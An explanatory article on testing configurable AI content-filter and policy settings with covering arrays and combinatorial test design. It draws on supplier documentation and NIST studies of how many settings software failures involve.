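# Testing configurable AI safety policies when there are too many combinations to test

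## Safety settings in AI products and how their combinations multiply

A company that builds a product on another company's AI model usually decides part of what the model may say. A game studio may want violent dialogue while a school using the same model wants none. Suppliers therefore sell models with adjustable safety controls, such as filters with several strengths, lists of forbidden topics, age modes, and rules in plain English. Together, these controls form a configurable safety policy. Each control is fairly easy to understand alone, but evaluators have a harder task because customers use the controls together, and each added control multiplies the number of possible combinations.

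Most of the terms needed to test such a policy have close counterparts in software engineering, which has long dealt with programs that have many options. A *setting* is one thing about the deployed system that someone can change, and a *value* is one of the options for that setting, so a violence filter with four strengths is one setting with four values. A *configuration* fixes one value for every setting. A *constraint* is a rule that forbids some combinations of values, and a configuration is *deployable* if the product's rules allow someone to run it. The *grader* is the person, program or other model that decides whether a response is a failure. An *interaction failure* is a failure that appears only when two or more settings have particular values at once. If there were no interaction failures, an evaluator would only need to check the settings one by one.

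### What three suppliers let customers change

Google's *Safety settings* covers the Gemini API, which developers' programs use to call Google's Gemini models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a filtering service called Bedrock Guardrails, and its *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the available filter strengths. Microsoft attaches guardrails to the models and agents (models that can call tools, such as a search engine) on its Foundry platform. All three work in roughly the same way. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, rates each prompt and response, and the setting determines which ratings lead to a block. The table lists the graded filters as documented between June and October 2026.

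| | Gemini API | Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous, jailbreak | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm |
| Values, most lenient first | Off, Block few, Block some, Block most | None, Low, Medium, High | Off, High, Medium, Low |
| What the rating measures | Probability that the text is unsafe | Confidence that the text is harmful | Severity of the content |
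| Default | Off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | None in the API: the customer must choose | Medium, on prompts and responses |

The reversed order in the Microsoft column is deliberate. At AWS, "Low" is the weakest filter that still blocks anything. At Microsoft, "Low" is the strictest value because it flags everything from low severity upward, although Microsoft's own table labels it "least restrictive". A customer who switched suppliers and kept the same setting names would turn strict filters into lenient ones. Names can also mislead in research code. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small student project, used a "mild" filter that blocks when the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.5 or more, and a "strict" filter that blocks less because its threshold is 0.8. A test record therefore needs to state what each value does as well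 as its name.

The ratings don't measure the same thing either. Google blocks by probability alone. In its example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might find the second sentence more severe. Customers on Google's enterprise platform can choose the measure. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, one method uses only probability, and the default method uses both probability and severity. The meaning of "block medium and above" on that platform therefore depends on which method is in use.

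Google's default setting is "Off", but built-in protections against core harms such as child endangerment stay on whatever the customer does. The only available information on the defaults in AWS's web console comes from a third party. Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, documentation for a tool that checks cloud configurations, lists the console's baseline as Medium for the five harm categories and High for prompt attacks.

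Five Gemini categories with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* specifies separate strengths for prompts and responses, so Bedrock's five harm categories alone have ten settings with four values each, which make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations. For each setting, the customer also chooses whether to block detected text or only report it. Each setting then has seven distinct states (off, or one of three strengths with one of two actions), which make 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, configurations.

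Constraints remove some of these combinations. The newer "Standard" tier of Bedrock's topic filter works only if the customer lets AWS route requests to other regions. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn off a content filter, so the configurations that can be deployed vary by customer. Microsoft also documents controls that have no effect on agents even when attached, so two configurations can have different settings but behave identically.

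Microsoft's rule for agents is a clear documented example of one setting changing what another does. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence detection is set to High, while the agent's is set to Low for user messages and final answers and has no setting for tools. The agent then runs at Low, and nothing scans for violence in what passes between it and its tools. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's. Even a thorough test of the model's guardrail is therefore informative about the agent only if the agent inherits that guardrail.

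### Thresholds, written policies and changed weights

In the filters above, ordinary code compares a classifier's rating with a threshold. The most basic version is an AWS interface that blocks nothing itself. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and customers set the threshold in their own programs.

Settings of this kind take little work to test. The evaluator collects and scores the responses once, then uses the stored scores to work out what any cut-off would have blocked. A stricter cut-off blocks everything that a looser one blocks, and perhaps more, so a value between two tested ones will block an amount between theirs. This holds only when the filter acts on finished text. If a filter removes a web page that an agent was about to read, the model writes something different, which the evaluator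 cannot predict from the stored scores.

A written policy is a safety rule in ordinary language that a model has to interpret. Bedrock also supports these, letting a customer define up to 30 denied topics in at most 200 characters each. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* warns against definitions with exceptions, such as "All contents except medical information", a wording problem that numeric settings don't have.

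Policies can be much longer. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) includes one for a game developer that permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. The paper's grader, a GPT-4 model, received the policy along with the prompt and the response, because one customer's policy can allow a fight scene that another's forbids. A grader that applied one fixed definition of harm would have marked permitted answers as failures.

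OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports on two models that label text according to a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3%, and OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The all-or-nothing scoring may make this performance look worse than it is. With five independent policies, 86% accuracy on each would give a joint score of about 47%. These models date from October 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but small error rates still compound for any customer who adds more policies.

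Stricter wording, unlike a stricter cut-off, also does not always catch more unsafe content. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, had a language model rewrite safety guidelines at graded levels of strictness, then measured the share of unsafe conversations a classifier caught under each version. That share did not rise steadily with the intended strictness, partly because the rewrites sometimes departed from the researchers' instructions. Jiang and colleagues eventually kept a pair of wordings only if they could show statistically that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the laxer one caught.

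They also tested deleting a rule. Under the full policy, the scoring model they had trained flagged 84.3% of the conversations that broke a given rule. With that rule removed, the rate fell by only 12.5 percentage points. It fell by 70.8 points when they added a sentence that explicitly allowed the content. Turning a written rule "off" can therefore mean either leaving it out or explicitly allowing what it prohibited, and a tester should treat these as separate values. Every new wording is also a new value, and the results for a strict and a lenient version don't set limits on the results for a version in between.

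Operators can also change the model itself. They may load an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), or switch to a copy that has had further training. The same OpenAI report shows that training a model for one task can change its behaviour on others. OpenAI trained its earlier gpt-oss models to label content, producing the safeguard models, and then compared the two families as ordinary chatbots, a use it advises against. In the larger model, the safety score on difficult conversations about self-harm intent fell from 0.950 to 0.864, and the score for withholding a forbidden phrase from a persistent user fell from 0.912 to 0.807. Resistance to revealing its hidden instructions rose from 0.832 to 0.993. OpenAI could not say why the models did worse overall on this group of tests. For testing purposes, a model with an adapter is a different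 model, so tests run without the adapter need to be repeated with it for all the other settings.

### An assistant with ten settings

The rest of the discussion uses one invented assistant. It has four content filters, for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and each can stand at Off, Low, Medium or High, with High the strictest. It also has six on/off switches:

- teen mode, for users under 18
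- professional medical mode, which lets the assistant answer clinical questions in full
- browsing
- code execution
- memory, which carries facts from one conversation into the next
- persona, a character that the customer has written

The filters are thresholds, but rescoring stored responses will not cover every case because the filters scan web pages and program output as well as the final answer. Teen mode, medical mode and persona are written instructions to the model. Browsing, code execution and memory change what text reaches the model, and therefore what the safety settings must handle, though they aren't safety policies themselves.

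Like teen protections in real products, teen mode changes several things at once. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists extra instructions to the model for teenage users, no advertising, and safe search on by default in the company's Atlas browser. The invented teen mode adds instructions, forces the sexual-content filter to High, and turns medical mode off.

Without constraints, there are 4⁴ × 2⁶ = 16,384 configurations. With teen mode off, the four filters and the five other switches are free, which leaves 4⁴ × 2⁵ = 8,192. With teen mode on, only three filters and four switches are free, which adds 4³ × 2⁴ = 1,024, for a total of 9,216 deployable configurations. Adding one more unconstrained switch would double that total.

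Suppose the evaluator has 500 test prompts and collects five responses to each because the model's answers vary. Testing one configuration then takes 2,500 responses, and testing all of them takes 23,040,000. Exhaustive testing is possible on a smaller scale. Abdulkadir combined four optional safety paragraphs in the model's instructions with three filter modes and ran all 48 configurations on 150 prompts each. At about eight seconds per response, that comes to about 16 hours of computing. At the same pace on the same single machine, testing the ten-setting assistant would take nearly six years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

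The obvious way to reduce the number of tests is to test each setting alone. The evaluator starts from a baseline, say all filters at Medium and all switches off, and changes one setting at a time, though turning on teen mode also changes the sexual-content filter. Twelve other filter values and six switches make eighteen changes. With the baseline, that comes to 19 configurations and 47,500 responses, which is an ordinary amount of work.

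Suppose the customer's persona is a cheerful fitness coach who keeps answers short, stays in character and never sends people to outside services. Someone who sounds distressed asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. With only the persona on, the assistant declines, because it doesn't discuss doses when medical mode is off. With only medical mode on, it gives the clinical answer and, as the medical instructions require, adds a crisis line and a suggestion to call a doctor. Both results are acceptable. With both on, it gives the dose in one breezy sentence and omits the crisis line and the suggestion to call a doctor, because the persona's instructions override the safeguard that made the medical answer acceptable. The self-harm filter doesn't help at any strength, because its classifier classifies the sentence as ordinary pharmacology.

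This failure occurs whenever medical mode and persona are both on. Teen mode must then be off, but the four filters and the other three switches can take any value, so the failure is present in 4⁴ × 2³ = 2,048 configurations, two in every nine that a customer could deploy. None of the 19 test configurations has both medical mode and persona on. A baseline with medical mode on would have caught this failure but missed others. The constraints allow 344 different pairs of values in this assistant, and the 19 test configurations contain 207 of them.

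## Covering arrays: how a few configurations can contain every small combination

Testing one setting at a time mostly repeats the same pairs of values. Each configuration of the ten-setting assistant contains 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of settings, so 19 configurations can contain at most 855 different pairs. The one-at-a-time list contained only 207, because each configuration was the baseline with one change and repeated most of the baseline's pairs. A list covers more pairs when its configurations differ from each other in many settings. A *covering array* is a list of configurations chosen so that every small combination of values occurs in at least one of them.

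Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) write such a list as CA(N; t, k, v) in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*. It is a table with N rows and k columns, where each row is a configuration to test, each column is a setting, and every setting has v values. The number t is the *strength*. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ possible combinations of values must appear in at least one row. Larger combinations need not all appear, and a combination may appear more than once. Testing with an array of strength 2 is called pairwise testing.

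### Five rows instead of sixteen

The smallest useful case has four on/off settings. These give 16 possible configurations, but a set of five can include every combination of values for any two settings.

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For settings A and B, row 1 has both off, row 2 has only B on, row 3 has only A on, and rows 4 and 5 have both on. Any other two settings also appear in all four combinations, because each setting has one row in which it alone is off. So the five rows contain all 24 pairs of values (six pairs of settings, four combinations each). NIST, the US standards institute, which has developed much of the free software for this kind of testing, uses the same five rows in its introduction to the subject.

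In the columns for A, B and C, the array's five rows are 000, 011, 101, 110 and 111. None has A on with B and C off, so the tests would miss a failure that needs those three values, even though it would occur in two of the 16 configurations (1000 and 1001). The array contains 20 of the 32 possible three-setting combinations, and the 12 missing ones each have one setting on and two off.

### How many rows it takes

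For pairs of on/off settings mathematicians know the exact answer. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, and ⌈x⌉ for x rounded up. Then N rows suffice for k settings exactly when

k ≤ C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉).

Four rows can handle three settings, five can handle four, six can handle ten, eight can handle 35, and ten can handle 126. Katona proved this around 1970, as did Kleitman and Spencer independently. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists several others who found it at about the same time.

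The construction starts with a row of zeros. The columns below it are all the strings of length N−1 that have exactly ⌈N/2⌉ ones. Any two columns both have a 0 in the first row. They have the same number of ones but in different places, so one row has a 1 in the first column and a 0 in the second, and another row has the reverse. Each column has ones in more than half of the remaining N−1 rows, so at least one row has a 1 in both. With N = 5, this produces the table above.

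No construction can do better. For even N, this follows from Sperner's lemma. Each column defines a set, the rows in which it is on. If two columns show all four combinations, neither set contains the other, and the same holds if either set is replaced by its complement. The k columns and their complements therefore give 2k sets, none of which contains another. Sperner's lemma limits N rows to at most C(N, N/2) such sets, so k can be at most half that number, which is C(N−1, N/2). The proof for odd N needs a harder theorem.

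Earlier testers had borrowed *orthogonal arrays* from experimental statistics. Every pair must occur equally often in these arrays, which takes far more tests. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) note in *The AETG System* that 100 on/off settings need 101 tests if the pairs must be balanced, but only ten if each pair need only occur at least once.

Beyond pairs of on/off settings, exact answers are rare. There is an easy upper bound, though, which comes from filling the table at random. If every value is equally likely, a particular t-way combination appears in a given row with probability v⁻ᵗ, and is absent from all N rows with probability (1−v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k, t) ways to choose the settings and vᵗ combinations for each choice, so the average number of missing combinations is

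C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1−v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ.

If that average is below 1, at least one table must have no missing combinations, because the number missing is a whole number and the tables can't all be above average. That table is a covering array with N rows. Twenty on/off settings form 190 pairs, each with 4 combinations, for a total of 760. The average is 1.02 with 23 rows and 0.76 with 24, so 24 rows are enough. The next table shows the same calculation for higher strengths, along with the number of responses needed at 2,500 per configuration, the figure used for the ten-setting assistant.

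| Strength, for 20 on/off settings | Combinations to cover | Rows that suffice | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 24 | 60,000 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 69 | 172,500 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 175 | 437,500 |
| 5 | 496,128 | 414 | 1,035,000 |
| 6 | 2,480,640 | 935 | 2,337,500 |

Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 configurations, so even the last line tests fewer than one in a thousand.

The bound is loose at the low end. By the exact formula, 8 rows are enough for pairs, and *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) provides free code that prints such a table. For triples, the minimum is 18 rows, while the bound gives 69. An 18-row array has been in the literature since at least 1993, but nobody could rule out 17 rows until Hiess and Kampel (2025) did so in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, using a computer search that ran for almost 512 days. Testers don't need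 the exact minimum, because running an extra row or two takes much less effort than such a search.

Drawing rows at random is a poor substitute for constructing an array, because the bound proves only that some table of that size covers every combination. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) report that a constructed array covers all triples of ten four-value settings in 151 tests, while random drawing takes about 914. The bound for that case is 569 rows, but 569 random rows still miss about one triple on average. The chance of any gap falls below half a percent only at around 914 rows.

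### Cheap in settings, expensive in strength

Setting the average equal to 1 and solving for N gives roughly

N ≈ vᵗ · (ln C(k, t) + t ln v).

The number of settings k appears only inside a logarithm. Since C(k, t) is less than kᵗ, doubling the number of settings adds a roughly fixed number of rows. For pairs of on/off settings, this bound gives about five extra rows, and the exact formula gives only one in the long run. Each new setting adds a column, so the existing rows can test it too. The number of configurations, by contrast, doubles with every on/off setting added.

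The number of rows must grow exponentially with the strength t, however the array is built. Take an array that covers all triples of on/off settings and split its rows by the value of the last setting. Every combination of values for two other settings must appear both with the last setting off and with it on. Each group of rows therefore covers all pairs of the remaining settings, so the full array needs at least twice as many rows as the smallest array that covers those pairs. With v values per setting, it needs at least v times as many. Hiess and Kampel showed that 17 on/off settings need 18 rows for triples, then used this argument to show that 18 settings need at least 36 rows for four-way combinations. A 36-row array was already known, so 36 is the minimum.

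Arrays generated by software follow the same pattern. For 20 settings with five values each, Kuhn and colleagues report 444 tests for triples and 3,019 for four-way combinations. Going from 20 settings to 30 raises the four-way figure by only 24%, to 3,749. An evaluator can therefore describe a product in detail, with a separate column for every switch, but has to choose the strength carefully. Which strength is worth the extra tests depends on how many settings real failures involve.

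The number of tests also depends heavily on how many values each setting can take. *IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues, 2007) covered the four-way combinations of ten settings with 46 tests when each setting had two values, 1,843 when each had five, and 28,985 when each had ten. Shortening a filter's list of values saves more tests than removing an on/off setting.

### Building an array one row at a time

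The AETG system, developed at the telecommunications research company Bellcore, builds an array one row at a time, based on a small theorem. If M pairs are still missing and every setting has v values, a random row contains each missing pair with probability 1/v², so the average row contains M/v² of them and some row contains at least that many. Adding the row with the most missing pairs therefore covers at least 1/v² of them each time, and the number of rows grows with the logarithm of the number of settings, as before.

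Finding the very best row can take far too long when there are many settings, so AETG settles for a good one. To make a candidate row, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the value that occurs in the most missing pairs and put it in the row.
2. Put the other settings in a random order.
3. Go through them in that order. Give each the value that completes the most missing pairs with the values already in the row.

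It makes 50 candidates this way, keeps the one that covers the most missing pairs, crosses those pairs off, and starts on the next row. It stops when no pairs are missing.

Greedy choices don't always produce the shortest list. With four on/off settings, suppose the first row is 0000, which contains six pairs. Both 1111 and 0111 would add six new ones, so the greedy rule could choose either. After 0111, the rows 1011, 1101 and 1110 add five, four and three pairs and complete a five-row array. After 1111, twelve pairs are missing, all with one setting on and the other off. A row can contain at most four of these, and no three rows can contain four each without overlap, so the finished array will have at least six rows. Cohen and colleagues run the procedure with 50 different random orders and keep the shortest result, which sometimes saves 10 to 20 percent of the rows.

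Covering arrays are short enough to be useful. Thirteen settings with three values each have 1,594,323 possible configurations, but 15 tests can include every pair of values from different settings. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline would take 27 tests and cover 390 of the 702 pairs.

### Building an array one setting at a time

Lei and colleagues' method, IPOG, adds columns instead. It starts with a complete array for the first t settings, then extends it one setting at a time. The slides *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* give a very small example, with two settings that have two values each and one that has three. For the assistant, these could be browsing, memory, and a filter set to Low, Medium or High.

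| Row | Browsing | Memory | Filter | How the row arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | Low | filter value added |
| 2 | on | off | Medium | filter value added |
| 3 | off | on | High | filter value added |
| 4 | off | off | Low | filter value added |
| 5 | off | on | Medium | new row |
| 6 | on | off | High | new row |

The first four rows start as the four combinations of browsing and memory. *Horizontal growth* gives each row a value for the new setting, chosen to contain as many missing pairs as possible. Four pairs are still missing: browsing off with Medium, browsing on with High, memory on with Medium, and memory off with High. *Vertical growth* then adds rows for the missing pairs, in this case two rows that each contain two pairs.

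At higher strengths, vertical growth leaves some cells blank. Lei and colleagues work through an example that covers all triples of three on/off settings and a fourth setting with three values. The procedure starts with the eight combinations of the first three settings. Adding the fourth creates 36 new triples, and horizontal growth covers 24 of them. For one of the remaining twelve, vertical growth adds a row with the first setting on, the second off, and the fourth at its first value. This triple doesn't include the third setting, so that cell stays blank until it can help cover another missing triple. The procedure ends with 14 rows. The minimum is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, which a careful arrangement by hand achieves.

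Unlike AETG, IPOG uses no random numbers, so the same settings in the same order always produce the same list. This helps an evaluator who later has to show how the tested configurations were chosen. Neither method guarantees the shortest array. At high strength, computer memory is often the limit, because simple versions of both methods keep track of every combination. Sarkar and Colbourn count 18.8 billion six-way combinations for only 54 settings with three values each. For common sizes, evaluators can download finished arrays from a NIST library instead of generating them.

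### When settings have different numbers of values

Real settings rarely all have the same number of values. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024) uses the term *mixed-level* for arrays whose columns have different numbers of values. Both construction methods handle these arrays without change. A mixed-level array of strength t needs at least as many rows as the product of its t largest numbers of values.

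Lei and colleagues tried their program on a module of aircraft collision-avoidance software with two ten-value settings, one four-value setting, two three-value settings and seven on/off settings. The program covered all pairs of values in 100 tests and all triples in 400. These are the minimums, because the two largest settings have 10 × 10 combinations and the three largest have 10 × 10 × 4. For six-way combinations it needed 10,919 tests, against a minimum of 7,200.

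A product with more settings can therefore need fewer tests. Cohen and colleagues generated pairwise tests for two releases of a network monitoring system. The first had 61 settings, 15 of them with four values, and took 41 tests. The second had 75 settings, only one of them with four values, and took 28 tests.

The ten-setting assistant needs at least 16 rows because two of its filters have four values each. The rules on teen mode raise the minimum to 17. Teen mode must occur with all four violence strengths, and always with the sexual-content filter at High. A 16-row array has only four rows with that filter at High, so teen mode would be on in all of them, and no row would combine High with teen mode off. Seventeen rows are enough, as this array shows. A dash means off, and "any" marks a cell that can hold any value.

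| Row | Violence | Hate | Sexual | Self-harm | Teen | Medical | Browsing | Code | Memory | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off | – | on | on | on | – | on |
| 2 | Low | Low | Off | Medium | – | – | – | on | – | – |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | Off | High | – | on | – | – | on | – |
| 4 | High | High | Off | Low | – | – | on | – | on | on |
| 5 | Off | Low | Low | Low | – | on | – | – | on | on |
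| 6 | Low | Off | Low | High | – | – | on | – | – | on |
| 7 | Medium | High | Low | Medium | – | on | on | on | on | – |
| 8 | High | Medium | Low | Off | – | – | – | on | – | – |
| 9 | Off | Medium | Medium | Medium | – | – | on | – | – | on |
| 10 | Low | High | Medium | Off | – | on | – | – | on | – |
| 11 | Medium | Off | Medium | Low | – | – | – | on | – | – |
| 12 | High | Low | Medium | High | – | on | on | on | on | on |
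| 13 | Off | High | High | High | on | – | – | on | – | – |
| 14 | Low | Medium | High | Low | on | – | on | on | on | on |
| 15 | Medium | Low | High | Off | on | – | on | – | – | on |
| 16 | High | Off | High | Medium | on | – | – | – | on | – |
| 17 | any | any | High | any | – | on | any | any | any | any |

These 17 configurations contain all 344 allowed pairs. They require 42,500 responses, 5,000 fewer than the one-at-a-time list. Medical mode and persona are on together in rows 1, 5 and 12, so the fitness coach's unsafe answer would now appear three times.

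The assistant allows 2,441 triples, but 17 rows can contain at most 2,040. Covering every triple would take at least 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 configurations. An evaluator who can't run that many can require higher strength among only a few settings of concern. If those are the self-harm filter, medical mode, persona and memory, all triples within the group fit into as few as 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 rows, so covering them need not make the list much longer.

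AETG supports this. It first builds an array of strength 3 for the chosen group, then treats those rows as partly filled configurations and completes them so that all the other pairs occur. In the same way, testers can require specific rows, such as the supplier's default configuration or one that a large customer uses, and the program fills in what is missing.

### Measuring the tests one already has

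Most evaluators already have a list of configurations that someone chose for other reasons. They can use the list alone to calculate what share of the t-way combinations it contains, without running the system.

Coverage can be counted in two ways, and the results can differ so much that a percentage is nearly useless unless the report names the count. One count is the share of *value* combinations that occur. The other is the share of *setting* combinations for which every value combination occurs. The one-at-a-time list for the assistant covers 60% of value pairs (207 of 344) but only 4% of setting pairs (2 of 45). The two complete setting pairs are teen mode with medical mode and teen mode with the sexual-content filter, where the product's rules forbid the combinations that the list would otherwise have missed. The five-row array for four on/off settings contains 62.5% of the value triples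 but completes none of the four setting triples.

In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei applied the second count to a real test suite for spacecraft software. Engineers had written 7,489 tests to check normal operation, fault scenarios and performance in a system with 82 variables. The suite tested every value combination for only 82% of the pairs of variables, although it tested at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of them. No variable had more than six values, so the minimum for complete pair coverage is 36 tests. The suite was about 200 times that size and still had gaps because the engineers had chosen the tests for other purposes.

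NIST offers a free program that does this counting. Once evaluators know which combinations are missing, they can use the existing tests as the first rows of an array and have a generator add only the rows needed to cover the missing combinations.

### What a clean result guarantees

Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompts on every row of a strength-t array and finds no failures. Then, for those prompts, no combination of t or fewer values causes a failure in any deployable configuration, tested or not. That is a strong statement about thousands of configurations nobody ran, and it depends on four assumptions:

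1. The list of settings and values is complete.
2. The outcome is repeatable, so that the same prompt in the same configuration always fails or always passes.
3. The grader is right.
4. The failure needs at most t settings, and no other effect hides it.

Given these, the proof takes two lines. If some combination of t or fewer values did cause a failure, the array would have a row containing it. That row would fail, the grader would notice, and the result would not have been clean. (If the result isn't clean, the array shows that something is wrong but not which of a failing row's 45 pairs is to blame.)

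The first assumption fits the assistant poorly. The persona column has only the values on and off, but each new persona wording is a new value, so the 17 rows contain no pairs with another customer's persona. They also contain no pairs with anything the table omits, such as the conversation's language or a new model version. Kampel describes each value in such a table as representing a group of inputs. That is easier to justify for a numeric threshold than for text that a model must interpret.

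Kampel also assumes a deterministic system, one that returns the same output for the same input. Language models, as customers normally run them, aren't deterministic. If the fitness coach omitted the crisis line in one answer out of twenty, all five responses in one configuration would still include it 77% of the time. The bad pair occurs in three rows, and all fifteen responses there would include the line 46% of the time. Making every combination occur more than once can help, and *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) gives a number of rows that suffices when each must occur at least λ times. But repetition can only make an occasional failure more likely to appear, and the probability that it will appear can't be calculated from the array alone.

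Grading is a problem in all software testing. Kuhn and colleagues call it the most glaring one, because a thousand generated tests are of little help to someone who can't tell what the right output is. Testers of ordinary programs can at least watch for crashes, which take no judgement to spot. But an assistant that gives a dose in one breezy sentence doesn't crash, and a grader that checks only whether the dose is correct will pass that answer in rows 1, 5 and 12 alike. A covering array lets a grader check more configurations, but the grader will still miss any fault it doesn't check for.

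JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, part of the documentation for a statistics program, states the fourth assumption explicitly: the failure has to occur in *all* tests that contain the combination. If medical mode and persona together cause a bad answer only while the self-harm filter is below High, the failure involves three settings, even if it looks like two. The 17-row array would happen to catch this failure in rows 1 and 5, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every failure that involves three settings.

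In ordinary software, one error often hides another because the first usually stops the program before it reaches the second. AETG therefore puts only one invalid input in each test. Content filters can hide failures in the same way. Each pair of filter strengths occurs in only one of the first 16 rows of the assistant's array. Violence Low with hate Off, for instance, is only in row 6, unless the tester also puts it in row 17. If the self-harm filter, which is set to High in row 6, blocks the whole reply, the evaluator doesn't learn what the violence and hate filters would have done, but the coverage count still includes the pair. A more accurate count would include a pair only when the response got far enough for both settings to matter.

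## How many settings it takes to trigger a software failure

If every test in a covering array of strength t passes, that rules out only failures that need t settings or fewer, so evaluators choosing t need to know how many settings real failures involve. Before the late 1990s, nobody had studied failures that need more than two settings. Researchers at NIST then began reading failure reports and counting the conditions each failure needed. For example, if a microwave oven fails when its power is High and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. Most advice on choosing a strength is still based on these counts.

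### Counting conditions in failure reports

The earliest data came from medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of recalls from the US Food and Drug Administration, 342 of them for devices controlled by software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo explain in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that only 109 of those records had enough detail to show how many conditions it took to trigger the failure. Testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of those 109 failures. Three failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four.

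In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) read bug reports from two programs still in development, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They read all 194 Mozilla reports marked verified, fixed and critical, and 171 Apache reports. One Mozilla report describes a window that stays blank until the user enters a search term, which they counted as one condition, opening the window.

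The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where engineers were developing and integrating a large system for collecting and storing scientific data. The table gives the cumulative share of failures in each set. The recall study did not count single-condition failures separately.

| Source of the failures | Reports | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most that any failure needed |
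|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | – | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Apache server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% | 6 or fewer |

Apache had the largest share of failures that required many conditions. Testing four-way combinations would have exposed 96.4% of its failures. Testing five-way combinations would have exposed no more, because the remaining 3.6%, about six reports, all needed six conditions.

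A fifth data set came from running tests instead of reading reports. NASA's Remote Agent software planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Its testers tried all pairs of input values and found over 80% of the bugs that made the planner produce a wrong plan or fail to find one. The same tests found only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces. The testers didn't go on to test combinations of three or more values, so nobody knows how many conditions the missed bugs needed. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults across all the investigations they knew of. That range is too wide to justify testing only pairs without knowing the kind of software.

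The medical devices, which were already in use, failed in simpler ways than products in development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the opposite, since testers should have removed the easy bugs before release. Some famous failures were also very simple. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it flew with a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and the warship USS Yorktown lost its whole network after someone entered a zero in one database field.

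### The step to "effectively exhaustive" testing

Kuhn and colleagues concluded from these counts that if no failure in a system needs more than n conditions, testing every n-way combination is as good as testing everything. This assumes that the system doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and that each variable has only a few distinct values. Nobody can know n in advance, so they proposed estimating it from similar systems and adding a margin. For example, if a long record for one kind of application contains no failure that needed more than four conditions, testers would cover all five-way combinations. For the software they had studied, they recommended four-way to six-way testing.

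Testing at strength six is a lot of work for an AI product, because the ten-setting assistant would need at least 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024 configurations, a ninth of those a customer can deploy, and 2.56 million responses.

NIST has since named the pattern the "interaction rule". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2024, says that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", adding "within reason!" Kuhn was more guarded on an older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describing the data from six studies as "certainly not conclusive".

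The main weakness of these counts is that they include only failures that somebody found, reported and described well. In the medical data, 233 of the 342 recalls were excluded for lack of detail. Testing every pair of settings would certainly have exposed 106 of the remaining 109, which is 97% of those recalls but 31% of the full 342. If complicated failures are harder to write up, the true share is between 31% and 97%, and the records are not detailed enough to narrow that range.

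Failures that depend on more settings are also harder to come across. Suppose that every setting has four values and users choose among them at random. A failure that needs two particular values turns up in one configuration in 16, and a failure that needs six turns up in one in 4,096. Even if a program contained equally many failures of both kinds, users would meet the two-setting kind 256 times as often. Kuhn and Reilly point out that the reports don't record how much testing people had done, and that the easier bugs may have come first.

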